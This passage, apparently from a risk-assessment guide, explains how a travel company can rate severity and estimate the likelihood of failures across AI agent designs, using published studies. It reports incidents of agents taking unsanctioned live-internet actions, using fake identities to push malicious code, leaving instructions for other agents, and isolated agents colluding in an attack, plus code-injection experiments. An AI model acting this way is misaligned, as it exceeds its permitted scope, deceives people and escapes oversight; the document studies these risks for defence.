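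Severity labels that rank failures without measuring how much worse each level is can settle a comparison only when one design has no more failures than the other at or above each level. Here, design A has more failures at or above level 2, but design B has more at or above level 4. The labels are therefore compatible with both conclusions, and the company has to know how much worse level 4 is than the lower levels.

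Each severity level is ten times the one below it, so raters don't need to be very precise. The $1,000 level covers costs from roughly $300 to $3,000, so a rater who picks the right level is within a factor of about three. When the company knows a cost more exactly, such as $60 for an unwanted change, it should use that figure instead.

*AI Harmonics* (2025) argues against assigning sizes to harms, on the grounds that raters may agree that financial loss is worse than minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but will probably disagree about how far apart these harms are. This is a serious objection to putting injuries and refunds on one scale. It matters less for a booking assistant, whose failures mostly lead to refunds, fees and staff time. The company can use a separate column for any harm it cannot sensibly price, as Kaplan and Garrick allowed.

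A single failure can also do several kinds of harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of AI health advice, rates such a failure by its most severe harm, because ordinal levels can't be added, and separately reports how many kinds of harm it does. If the company estimates losses in dollars, it can add them, as long as it counts each loss only once.

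### Typical case, worst credible case or full distribution

A failure described as "discloses another customer's records" could expose one phone number or a thousand. Pan and colleagues describe this as a common pattern in agents, where most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. A rater who gives such a failure a single severity rating has to specify which case it refers to.

The travel company might estimate that 86% of disclosures would involve one customer and cost about $1,000, that 11% would involve about a hundred customers and cost $10,000, and that 3% would involve about a thousand customers and cost $100,000. The typical case is then $1,000. The average is

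0.86 × $1,000 + 0.11 × $10,000 + 0.03 × $100,000 = $4,960

The rarest outcome accounts for $3,000 of that average, so an analyst who rated only the typical case would miss most of the expected loss.

The worst credible case also needs a definition, because people can always imagine a worse one. One option is the loss that at most one in a hundred occurrences would exceed, which is $100,000 here. The design affects this figure through its blast radius, which is the most damage a failing component can do with its permissions.

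The full distribution contains both the typical and worst credible cases, and it is not much harder to collect. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to spread probability over the five severity levels instead of choosing one. The travel company's engineers could do the same for each failure mode by dividing 100 points among the six levels. The points describe what happens once a failure has occurred, so the engineers would estimate its frequency separately.

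The most damaging mistake is to rate one design on its typical case and another on its worst credible case. If the engineers rate the single agent's disclosures at the typical $1,000 and the orchestrator's at the worst credible $100,000, the orchestrator will look a hundred times worse even if both designs have the same distribution of losses. This can easily happen when one design has a year of logs, mostly of ordinary failures, and the other exists only as a diagram.

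Rating every failure by a bad case is consistent, but it can make the ratings useless. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent failures, rates twelve examples, using a typical high-stakes scenario wherever the consequences depend heavily on context. It rates five as critical and seven as high. The review presents these ratings as the authors' own illustrative judgements. They may be reasonable for hospitals and banks, but a travel company could not use them to decide what to fix first.

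### How the Princeton study scored harm

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench is closer to the travel company's business because its agent changes bookings, cancels them and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Each model attempted every task five times. A judge model, GPT-4o, then checked the record of each attempt for broken rules, such as a wrong refund, an unauthorized change or a skipped identity check.

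The compliance score, S_comp, is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score, S_harm, covers only the tasks with one. Each of these gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high), and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine into a safety score:

safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

An agent that breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks has a compliance score of 0.90. If eight of the violations are low severity, one is medium and one is high, their average weight is (8 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 10 = 0.35, so the harm score is 0.65 and the safety score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.965.

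The harm score can mislead by itself. If the developers eliminate the eight low violations, the average weight of the remaining two rises to 0.75 and the harm score falls from 0.65 to 0.25, although the agent has only improved. The combined score correctly reflects the improvement by rising to 0.985.

On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. This suggests that the travel company should pay particular attention to the risk of its assistant charging the wrong amount. High-severity violations were rare, and the newest leading models broke the fewest rules overall.

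The weights are the weakest part of the method. A grave violation counts only four times as much as a low one, so four slightly wrong refunds in 100 tasks produce the same safety score, 0.99, as one deleted database. If each severity level counted ten times as much as the one below it, a grave violation would count a hundred times as much as a low one. Converting the judge's ratings into weights compresses the range further. The judge rates errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions place exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, which they call "high". The study then treats ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so exposing personal data gets a weight of 0.5, only twice that of a merely wrong answer.

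Rabanser and colleagues attribute their formula to Kaplan and Garrick, even though those two objected to defining risk as a product. Rabanser and colleagues do, however, keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that the average cannot hide rare disasters.

The study also cannot show which architecture is safer, because it used one scaffold (the software around the model) for each benchmark and so compares models rather than designs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could give very different results. They also excluded deliberate attacks. The travel company could still reuse the procedure by running one model in all four designs, adding hostile emails and replacing the weights with its own costs.

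### Four criteria for severity

Syed and colleagues base their ratings on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy when it fails, and how easily the failure can be detected before it causes harm. Scope and reversibility describe the harm, so they belong in a severity rating.

Autonomy mostly affects whether a failure takes effect. If an employee has to approve every cancellation, fewer wrong cancellations go through, but when one does, the customer still loses the room. Raising the severity rating for autonomous designs would count this difference twice, because their failure rate already includes it.

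Detectability causes a similar problem in an FMEA that scores detection separately. The risk priority number multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection, often on ten-point scales. If a wrong charge scores 4 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for difficulty of detection, the product is 96. A rater who raises severity to 6 because the charge is hard to notice counts detectability twice and gets 144, 50% more for the same failure.

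Late discovery can still make the harm worse. A wrong date does little harm if the customer notices it within the hour, and much more if she notices it at the hotel desk. The company can include this in its distribution of losses by estimating how many wrong dates customers discover early and how many on arrival. It should then leave late discovery out of any separate detection score. The chance of catching the mistake before the assistant changes the booking belongs with likelihood or detection instead.

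### When raters disagree

Even with anchors, people will rate the same effect differently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured how well coders agreed on a random sample of 150 before they discussed their answers. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on the failure mode and on which incidents to flag as worst cases. In Waghmare and Sufi's work on reversibility, an AI-assisted reviewer approved 148 ratings, and only 75 of them matched the original labels.

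The travel company should therefore have each person score the effects independently and write a one-line reason before the group discusses them. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker may set the rating for everyone. Saeri and colleagues used a more formal version, the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise. This helps separate real disagreement from misunderstood definitions. Because severity depends only on the effect, the company can also hide from raters which design produced it. They can judge "a stranger receives a hundred phone numbers" without knowing whether an orchestrator was involved.

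Suppose three raters rate a disclosure at levels 3, 3 and 5. Averaging the levels gives 3.67, or about $4,600, while averaging the dollar amounts gives $34,000. Before choosing an average, the company should ask why the ratings differ. The third rater may have pictured a thousand customers' records while the others pictured one. If so, they should split the scenario into separate outcomes. If they still disagree about the same outcome, the company should record the range of ratings and check whether its choice of design changes within that range.

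Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Owiredu-Ashley had three models from different companies judge 188 episodes. The judges' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet all three rated every escalation chain at L4 instead of L6, because they rated the worst single action and didn't account for how later steps made it worse. A company that uses model judges should have people check some of the most serious cases, including those on which the judges agree.

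## Estimating likelihood

To compare designs, the travel company also needs to know how often each failure happens. It can work this out from the number of failures and the amount of use in which they occurred, which reliability engineers call the exposure. It needs both because twelve wrong changes would be alarming in 100 emails but excellent in 100,000.

The company can estimate how likely failures are from its own logs, repeated test runs, deliberately introduced faults, mock attacks and the judgement of people who know the system. These sources produce different kinds of numbers, most of which have to be converted into a rate per email.

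### Field records and their denominators

The disengagements of self-driving cars in California, which Pan and colleagues reanalysed, show how much the exposure matters.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Clearly different from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | No |
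| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | Yes |

Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile, and Zoox's rate was about seven times as high. Waymo had the most disengagements in total and Pony AI the fewest, but totals don't account for distance driven. Waymo's cars drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox's drove only about 98,000.

The monthly changes come from a model in which each company's rate per mile rises or falls by a constant percentage. The simplest version assumes events occur independently, so the variance of a monthly count equals its mean. Under this assumption, Waymo's decline was 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence of improvement. However, the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what the assumption implies. When Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to match, the decline was only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and they concluded that the honest course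 was to keep monitoring and not report progress.

Extra variation of this kind can come from bad months, new routes or changes in the fleet. The booking assistant's errors will also vary for reasons like these. If a hotel sends faulty data one afternoon and the assistant makes nine wrong changes as a result, all nine share one cause. Treating them as independent events would make the company's estimate look more precise than it is.

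Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls as the agent equivalent of miles driven. To compare designs, the travel company still needs the number of failures per email. It also has to decide which events to count. Disengagement records count takeovers rather than crashes, and they miss dangerous driving during which nobody took over. Customer complaints also miss some failures, because some customers never notice a wrong room type and others don't bother to write.

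Other companies' incident reports seldom state how much the agent was used, so they can't provide a failure rate. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using those reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

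### Repeated runs and injected faults

The company has field records only for the design it already uses, but it can test every design. Each test email needs several runs, because an agent can handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. Rabanser and colleagues recorded five attempts at each task and found that none of the models was very consistent in whether it succeeded, even with the randomness setting at zero on the models that allow it.

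Repeated runs also show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An assistant that fails in 20% of runs may always fail on the same fifth of the emails, in which case the company can send that kind of request to staff. Or it may fail one time in five on any email, in which case the company can't predict which replies to check.

The wording of the test emails matters too. Rabanser and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. A test set written by one engineer in one style could therefore give a misleadingly low failure rate.

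Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and recording what the agent does. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults in tool calls, logins and interfaces with a probability of 20%, and most of the models they tested coped well. Such a high fault rate produces useful cases quickly, but the result is the chance of failure given a fault, so it has to be multiplied by how often the fault occurs in real use. Suppose the single agent sends a false confirmation after 10% of injected timeouts, and the real booking system times out on one email in 500. Timeouts would then cause false confirmations at a rate of 0.10 × 1/500, or one per 5,000 emails, which is 20 a year at 100,000 emails a year.

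Every design should be tested on the same emails with the same faults. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), an agent benchmark, replays identical faults under each condition and then applies McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one version fails and the other does not. Suppose the single agent fails on 30 of 1,000 test emails and the orchestrator on 20, including 15 on which both fail. The single agent alone then fails on 15 emails, and the orchestrator alone on five. If the designs were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 30 with 20 would calculate about 15% and might dismiss the difference as chance.

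### What zero failures can prove

The most harmful failures may never appear in a test. Suppose a design handles 300 test emails without disclosing anyone's records. If the true chance of a disclosure is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

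The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so the result is still compatible with 1,000 disclosures a year in 100,000 emails. The exact requirement for 1% is 299 runs, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for test prompts. Fewer runs are needed if the tester accepts less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software that learns by trial and error, replaces the 0.05 with the chance of error the tester accepts, and needs about 45 clean runs to rule out a rate above 5% with 90% confidence.

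When a test finds no failures, neither zero nor the upper bound is an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose one design has no disclosures in 300 runs and another has two in 3,000. The 95% upper bound is about 1% for the first design and 0.21% for the second (about 6.3/n for two failures). An analyst who enters zero for the first design and 2 in 3,000 for the second is favoring the first for having been tested less.

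The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs consist of 60 emails, each repeated five times, and the outcome depends mostly on the email, the company has about 60 trials and the bound is nearer 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, raises the question of how thoroughly people searched for events when they report none. If the reviewers of the test runs would spot only 60% of disclosures, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n.

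Reports of a 0% failure rate often don't make clear what was counted or out of how many. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared claims by AI developers and found that the developers counted different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of between 5 and 30 attempts succeeded. A published 0% may also be rounded, so without the denominator a reader can't tell whether there were any failures.

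Clean records are especially weak evidence for choosing between two low failure rates. In Kaur's example, a record of 520 clean prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely if the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 1,000. It would take about 4,600 clean prompts to make the record ten times as likely under the lower rate. A company that hopes a new design will halve the rate of an already rare failure won't learn much from a test of a few hundred emails.

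### Failures too rare to wait for

Under the 3/n rule, it takes about three million runs without a failure to show that a failure happens no more than once in a million emails. The travel company would need 30 years to receive that many emails. A simulation would be faster, but the company would have to write three million realistic emails that differed in the ways that matter. If one run failed, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million runs.

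Accelerated testing needs far fewer runs if the company knows when the failure can occur and can create those conditions on purpose. Suppose the assistant can disclose records only when two customers have the same name and the database returns both, which happens in one email in 10,000. The engineers create that situation 300 times and see no disclosure. This gives an upper bound of 1% on the disclosure rate in that situation, and so one in a million across all emails. Testing on ordinary emails would take three million runs to reach the same bound. The bound holds only if the engineers have the right frequency for the situation and disclosures can't happen outside it, and the second condition is hard to establish.

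The company can also estimate likelihood by counting precursors, the near misses that come before a serious failure, because they happen more often than the failure itself. If a scan of outgoing mail stops 38 disclosures in a year, and tests with planted records show that it misses 5% of them, there were about 40 attempts and about two succeeded. Disengagements are precursors in roughly this sense. Precursors are useful only if they reliably precede the serious failure, and a disclosure that the scan cannot recognise would leave no near misses to count.

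The third way is to split the failure into steps and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks that an agent must complete in a fixed order, such as the stages of an attack. It shows that the overall risk depends on whether a failed attempt erases the agent's progress. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing k steps within B attempts, each with a small probability p of success, is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With three steps, 100 attempts and a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, the overall chance is about 1 in 10 million if the agent starts over after each failure and about 1 in 6,000 if it keeps its progress.

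The same test results can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a sequence of four steps, with ten clean tests of each. These results support 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing all four steps stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if progress survives. For the booking assistant, which case applies might depend on whether it starts afresh with every email or remembers earlier ones from the same sender.

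Testing steps separately also assumes that, whatever happened in earlier steps, the chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than when measured from the prepared starting point. The tests don't check this assumption. An attacker who learns something useful in the first step may find the second easier than it was in the test.

### From attack success to successful attacks

An attack success rate is not a likelihood, because it leaves out how often anyone attacks. The quantity that belongs in the comparison is

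successful attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt

Suppose 200 of the company's 100,000 emails each year are hostile. If 10% succeed against the single agent and 1% against the privilege-separated design, the company can expect 20 successful attacks a year with the single agent and two with the privilege-separated design. If somebody posts a successful attack email online and attempts rise to 5,000 a year, those numbers rise to 500 and 50, even if the attack success rates stay the same.

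Even these numbers hold only if attackers behave as the testers did. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying and sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who can't get past the form may instead try to mislead the staff who handle what the assistant passes on. The number of attempts and the tactics both depend on the design, so the company shouldn't measure them for one design and apply the results to the others. It can give the testers time to adapt to each design, then calculate the annual figures for low, medium and high numbers of attempts.

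How much a failed attack reveals about a system's safety depends on the attack. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Another attack also succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems, but it succeeds 85% of the time against safe ones, so a single failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An attack that defeats nearly every design is therefore of little use for comparing them, even if it makes an impressive demonstration.

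### A rate measured with the safeguards off

Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the testers tried to provoke the harm, how they scored it, which threat they assumed and how they drew the sample. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much such conditions can affect the rate.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm.

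The 8% averages over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7%, if the five share a single rate.

AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look unsolvable within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid deceiving people. The configurations that AISI tested are not on sale, and AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The travel company therefore can't estimate its own failures by multiplying 8% by its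 100,000 emails, but it can use the test as evidence that the failure is possible and as a reason to find out what its own agent does when it has open internet access and receives an impossible request.

The 10 runs were not independent either. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort by one agent. One agent also left public instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

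### Failures that happen together

Dependence between failures matters most when a design relies on several safeguards. Suppose two models check every booking change, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they share a weakness, both can miss as many as 10%, in which case the second model catches nothing that the first missed.

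The calculation for any pair of checkers is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

An intermediate case is more likely than either extreme. Suppose 4% of wrong changes involve an ambiguous date that neither checker can interpret, and the remaining misses are independent. About 4.4% of wrong changes then get past both checkers. An analyst who assumed all misses were independent would predict less than a quarter of that rate.

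Reliability engineers call the failure of several components through a shared weakness a common-cause failure. Two checkers can share a model, a prompt, a database or a misleading summary from the same reading agent. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 guide that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. Pan and colleagues, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence. (Agents can also amplify one another's errors as they pass work along, which is a separate effect.)

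Dependence can likewise undermine an estimate made by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, one hidden condition determines whether every attempt succeeds. If the condition holds 10% of the time, each of two steps succeeds in 10% of tests, but an attack that needs both steps also succeeds 10% of the time, rather than the 1% that multiplying would give.

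Having many agents offers no protection if they can influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI model evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another in July 2026, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

The travel company can measure how dependent the two checkers' failures are by giving both the same 200 deliberately wrong changes. If each misses 20, and 12 of those are the same, both fail on 6% of the changes. Testing them on separate batches would show each checker's 10% miss rate but not the overlap. The sample should include cases likely to defeat both, such as ambiguous dates and misleading summaries, weighted by how often they occur in real mail.

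### Using expert judgement

Some entries will still have no usable data, especially the number of attacks a new service will attract. The company then has to ask people who know the system, and should do so in terms they can picture. "How many of next year's 100,000 emails will try to steal another customer's records?" is easier to answer than "What is the probability of an attack?" Each person should give a low, a middle and a high figure before hearing anyone else's, as the raters did for severity.

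The company can check its experts by including a few questions whose answers are already in the logs. If an expert's ranges contain the true figure only half the time, the ranges are too narrow. The experts also need to know the test conditions, or they may repeat an attack success rate as if it were a forecast.

Engineers can start with a judgement and correct it with later evidence. Suppose they expect one disclosure per 1,000 emails and give that opinion the same weight as 500 emails of experience, so it counts as half a failure in 500 emails. If the trial then handles 2,000 emails with no disclosures, the estimate becomes 0.5 / 2,500, or one in 5,000. If it produces three disclosures, the estimate is 3.5 / 2,500, or 1.4 per 1,000. Because the weight is a choice, the company should repeat the calculation with weights of 100 and 2,000 emails. If different weights lead it to choose different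 designs, it needs a longer trial.

Reid and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence and increasing exposure in stages, which lets the company see where its sources disagree. Suppose test runs suggest two wrong changes per 1,000 emails and the first month of real use produces six. Averaging them to four would hide the difference. The real emails may be harder, the testers may have missed errors, or one bad afternoon may have produced most of the failures. Until the company knows which, it should keep both figures beside the entry, along with their exposures. It should also record the model version they came from, because a new model makes the old estimates unreliable.

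## What experiments show about failures in different designs

Published experiments can give the travel company an idea of which failures to expect before it pays for its own tests. Several research teams have run different designs on the same tasks or against the same attacks. Their main results are hard to apply to a booking assistant because the teams counted different things as failures and a design that works well with one model can work badly with another.

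### Five designs on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared five designs on six benchmarks. It tested them with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight on two of the benchmarks), for a total of 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. Every design had the same prompts and tools.

The study covered five designs. The first three are a single agent, an orchestrator with three specialists, and three peer agents that debate until they agree. In the fourth, three agents work on the task without communicating, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. The fifth is a hybrid in which an orchestrator's specialists can also message one another. The study did not include privilege separation.

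The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and the relative change under three other designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
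| Step-by-step planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. Independent agents did 1.7% better, and the orchestrator did 19.2% worse.

Comparing risks requires failure rates, which change by different proportions than success rates do. On financial research, the orchestrator cut failures by 43%, from 65.1% of tasks to 36.9%. On planning, independent agents nearly doubled the failure rate, from 43.2% to 83.0%.

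Kim and colleagues looked at the agents' logs to find out why. Financial questions divide naturally, so one specialist can read the regulatory news, another can search company filings and a third can look at operations before the orchestrator combines their findings. PlanCraft asks an agent to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. The orchestrator had one specialist research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third specialist did any necessary work.

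Workbench is the closest of the six to the travel company's business, because its agents handle email, calendars and customer records with 16 tools. The orchestrator succeeded on 62.1% of those tasks and the single agent on 62.9%. This suggests that an orchestrator would make little difference to how well the booking assistant handles routine requests.

Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their own results include two exceptions. Peers still did better than a single agent on Workbench, where the single agent's success rate was well above 45%, and the orchestrator did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent's rate was well below 45%. The statistical support is also weaker than they suggest. The 260 combinations come from only six benchmarks, and when the team allowed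 for this, the term in their model that represents the rule was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term that remained significant (p = 0.004) means only that the other designs also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

The fitted equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It did worse on three newer models tested on web research. It predicted that the hybrid would do best with each of them, but an orchestrator or a group of peers did better every time.

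Kim and colleagues say that they gave every design an equal computing budget, but their appendix lists a maximum of 10 steps for the single agent and 45 for the orchestrator's three specialists combined (three steps each in up to five rounds). Some of the gain on financial research may therefore come from extra work that a single agent could also have done. Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, had only 20 tasks each, so the result for any one combination is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

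### What counts as an error

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrator, with the single agent set at 1. These factors can't be ratios of wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on about 53% of tasks and no design could fail twice as often as that.

Kim and colleagues define this "trace-level" factor as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures between agents, and estimate it from the tokens in the agents' logs. They define a separate task-level factor as the ratio of two failure rates:

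task-level factor = failure rate with several agents / failure rate with one agent

Based on overall success rates, this factor is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for the orchestrator. Independent agents also made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent did, while the designs in which agents check one another (orchestrator, peer and hybrid) averaged 22.7% fewer. In the same experiment, then, the error level of independent agents was 17.2, 1.18 or 1.05 times that of the single agent, depending on what counts as an error.

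The travel company should compare failed tasks, since those are what customers experience, and count extra computation as a running cost. There are other reasons to be wary of the factor of 17.2. Independent agents exchange no messages, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them, so it is hard to see why coordination failures would create the most work for them. The factor also had no significant effect of its own on success in the team's statistical model (p = 0.658).

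The breakdown of errors by type is more useful for a list of failure modes.

| Type of error | Single-agent baseline | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself or its own premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Calculates a figure that is more than 5% out | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out information established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
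| Misreads a message or clashes over tasks | Cannot occur | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

In the third row, the single agent surprisingly left out earlier information more often than the orchestrator did, even though it has no handoffs in which a detail could get lost. Kim and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's lower rate to the step in which it combines its specialists' findings. Handoffs also caused failures, but only a few unless a design had many links between agents. The hybrid, which has the most links, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4% and the highest rate of calculation errors, at 26.4%. These percentages don't measure how much harm the errors would do.

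### A simple model of how errors add up

A little arithmetic explains why dividing a task can make it less reliable, and how good an orchestrator's checking has to be to make up for it. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each errs with probability p, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The task succeeds only if every agent gets its part right, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

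P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If three agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the task fails 14.3% of the time. Adding the three error rates gives an upper bound of 15%, which is slightly too high because it counts a task more than once when more than one agent errs on it. The upper bound holds even when the errors are correlated.

Now suppose an orchestrator catches and corrects a share d of the errors. The chance of an uncorrected error falls from p to p(1 − d), and

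P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If the orchestrator catches 70% of errors, each specialist's effective error rate is 1.5% and the task fails 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than with one agent that does the whole task with a 5% error rate. For small p, the orchestrated design matches the single agent when d is about 1 − 1/n, so the orchestrator has to catch two-thirds of the errors with three specialists and 90% with ten. The orchestrator also makes mistakes. If it spoils 1% of tasks, the failure rate rises to 5.4%, which is higher than the single agent's.

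The model cannot produce an amplification factor greater than n. Kim and colleagues' independent design had three agents, so a factor of 17.2 must measure something other than wrong results. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) also derives an error amplification theorem from the way a system's parts connect, but checks it only for qualitative agreement with published benchmarks. Such formulas are useful for predicting whether a change will raise or lower the failure rate, but the company still has to measure p and d.

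The model also assumes that the task depends on every agent's work. If three agents instead do the same task and the majority answer wins, a 5% error rate for each agent becomes 0.7% for the group, provided their errors are independent. Shared weaknesses push that figure back towards 5%, as they do with two checkers.

The share that a checker catches depends heavily on its model. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, 2025) measured how often malicious code inserted into a coding agent's work survived into the final program, using 164 programming problems. When a reviewing agent and a testing agent checked the work, and all the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the code survived in 1.42% of cases if the researchers inserted it once and in 6.71% if they inserted it after every revision. With two smaller models, Code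 Llama and Mistral 7B, it survived in roughly 95% of cases either way. In the simple model, this means d was above 90% with GPT-4.1 mini and around 5% with the smaller models, although the design was the same.

The extra checking required more model calls. With GPT-4.1 mini and no attack, a coding agent alone used 164, while the team with a reviewer and a tester used 529 and was not clearly more accurate.

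A low attack success rate can simply mean that an agent is bad at its task. In a design with a tester but no reviewer, malicious code inserted once survived in 92% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini, but in only about 24% to 27% with the weaker models. This is probably because the weaker models' programs kept failing their tests, so the coding agent rewrote them and removed the malicious code in the process.

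### How one error spreads

Agents can adopt one another's mistakes, which the simple model leaves out. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with the kind of mathematics that epidemiologists use for infections. Suppose one of the travel company's agents wrongly comes to believe that a certain hotel no longer allows date changes. In each round, every agent that reads its output adopts the false claim with probability β, and an agent that already holds it drops it with probability δ.

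A table of numbers, A, records who reads whom, with a 1 where one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. Let s(t) be the list of probabilities that each agent holds the claim in round t. While those probabilities are still small,

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged. The first part is what remains of the claim after some agents have dropped it, and the second is new adoption. Over several rounds, the claim's reach multiplies by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each time. Here ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it reflects how strongly the network feeds a claim back into itself. The claim grows when that multiplier exceeds 1, which gives the condition

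βρ(A) > δ

The spread of a false claim depends on ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. For four peers who all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. For an orchestrator with three specialists who communicate only with it, ρ(A) is √3, or about 1.73. If agents adopt a false claim 10% of the time and drop it 20% of the time, multiplying ρ(A) by the adoption rate gives 0.30 for the peers. This is above the drop rate of 0.20, so the claim grows by 10% a round. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the orchestrator design, which is below the drop rate, so the claim slowly dies out.

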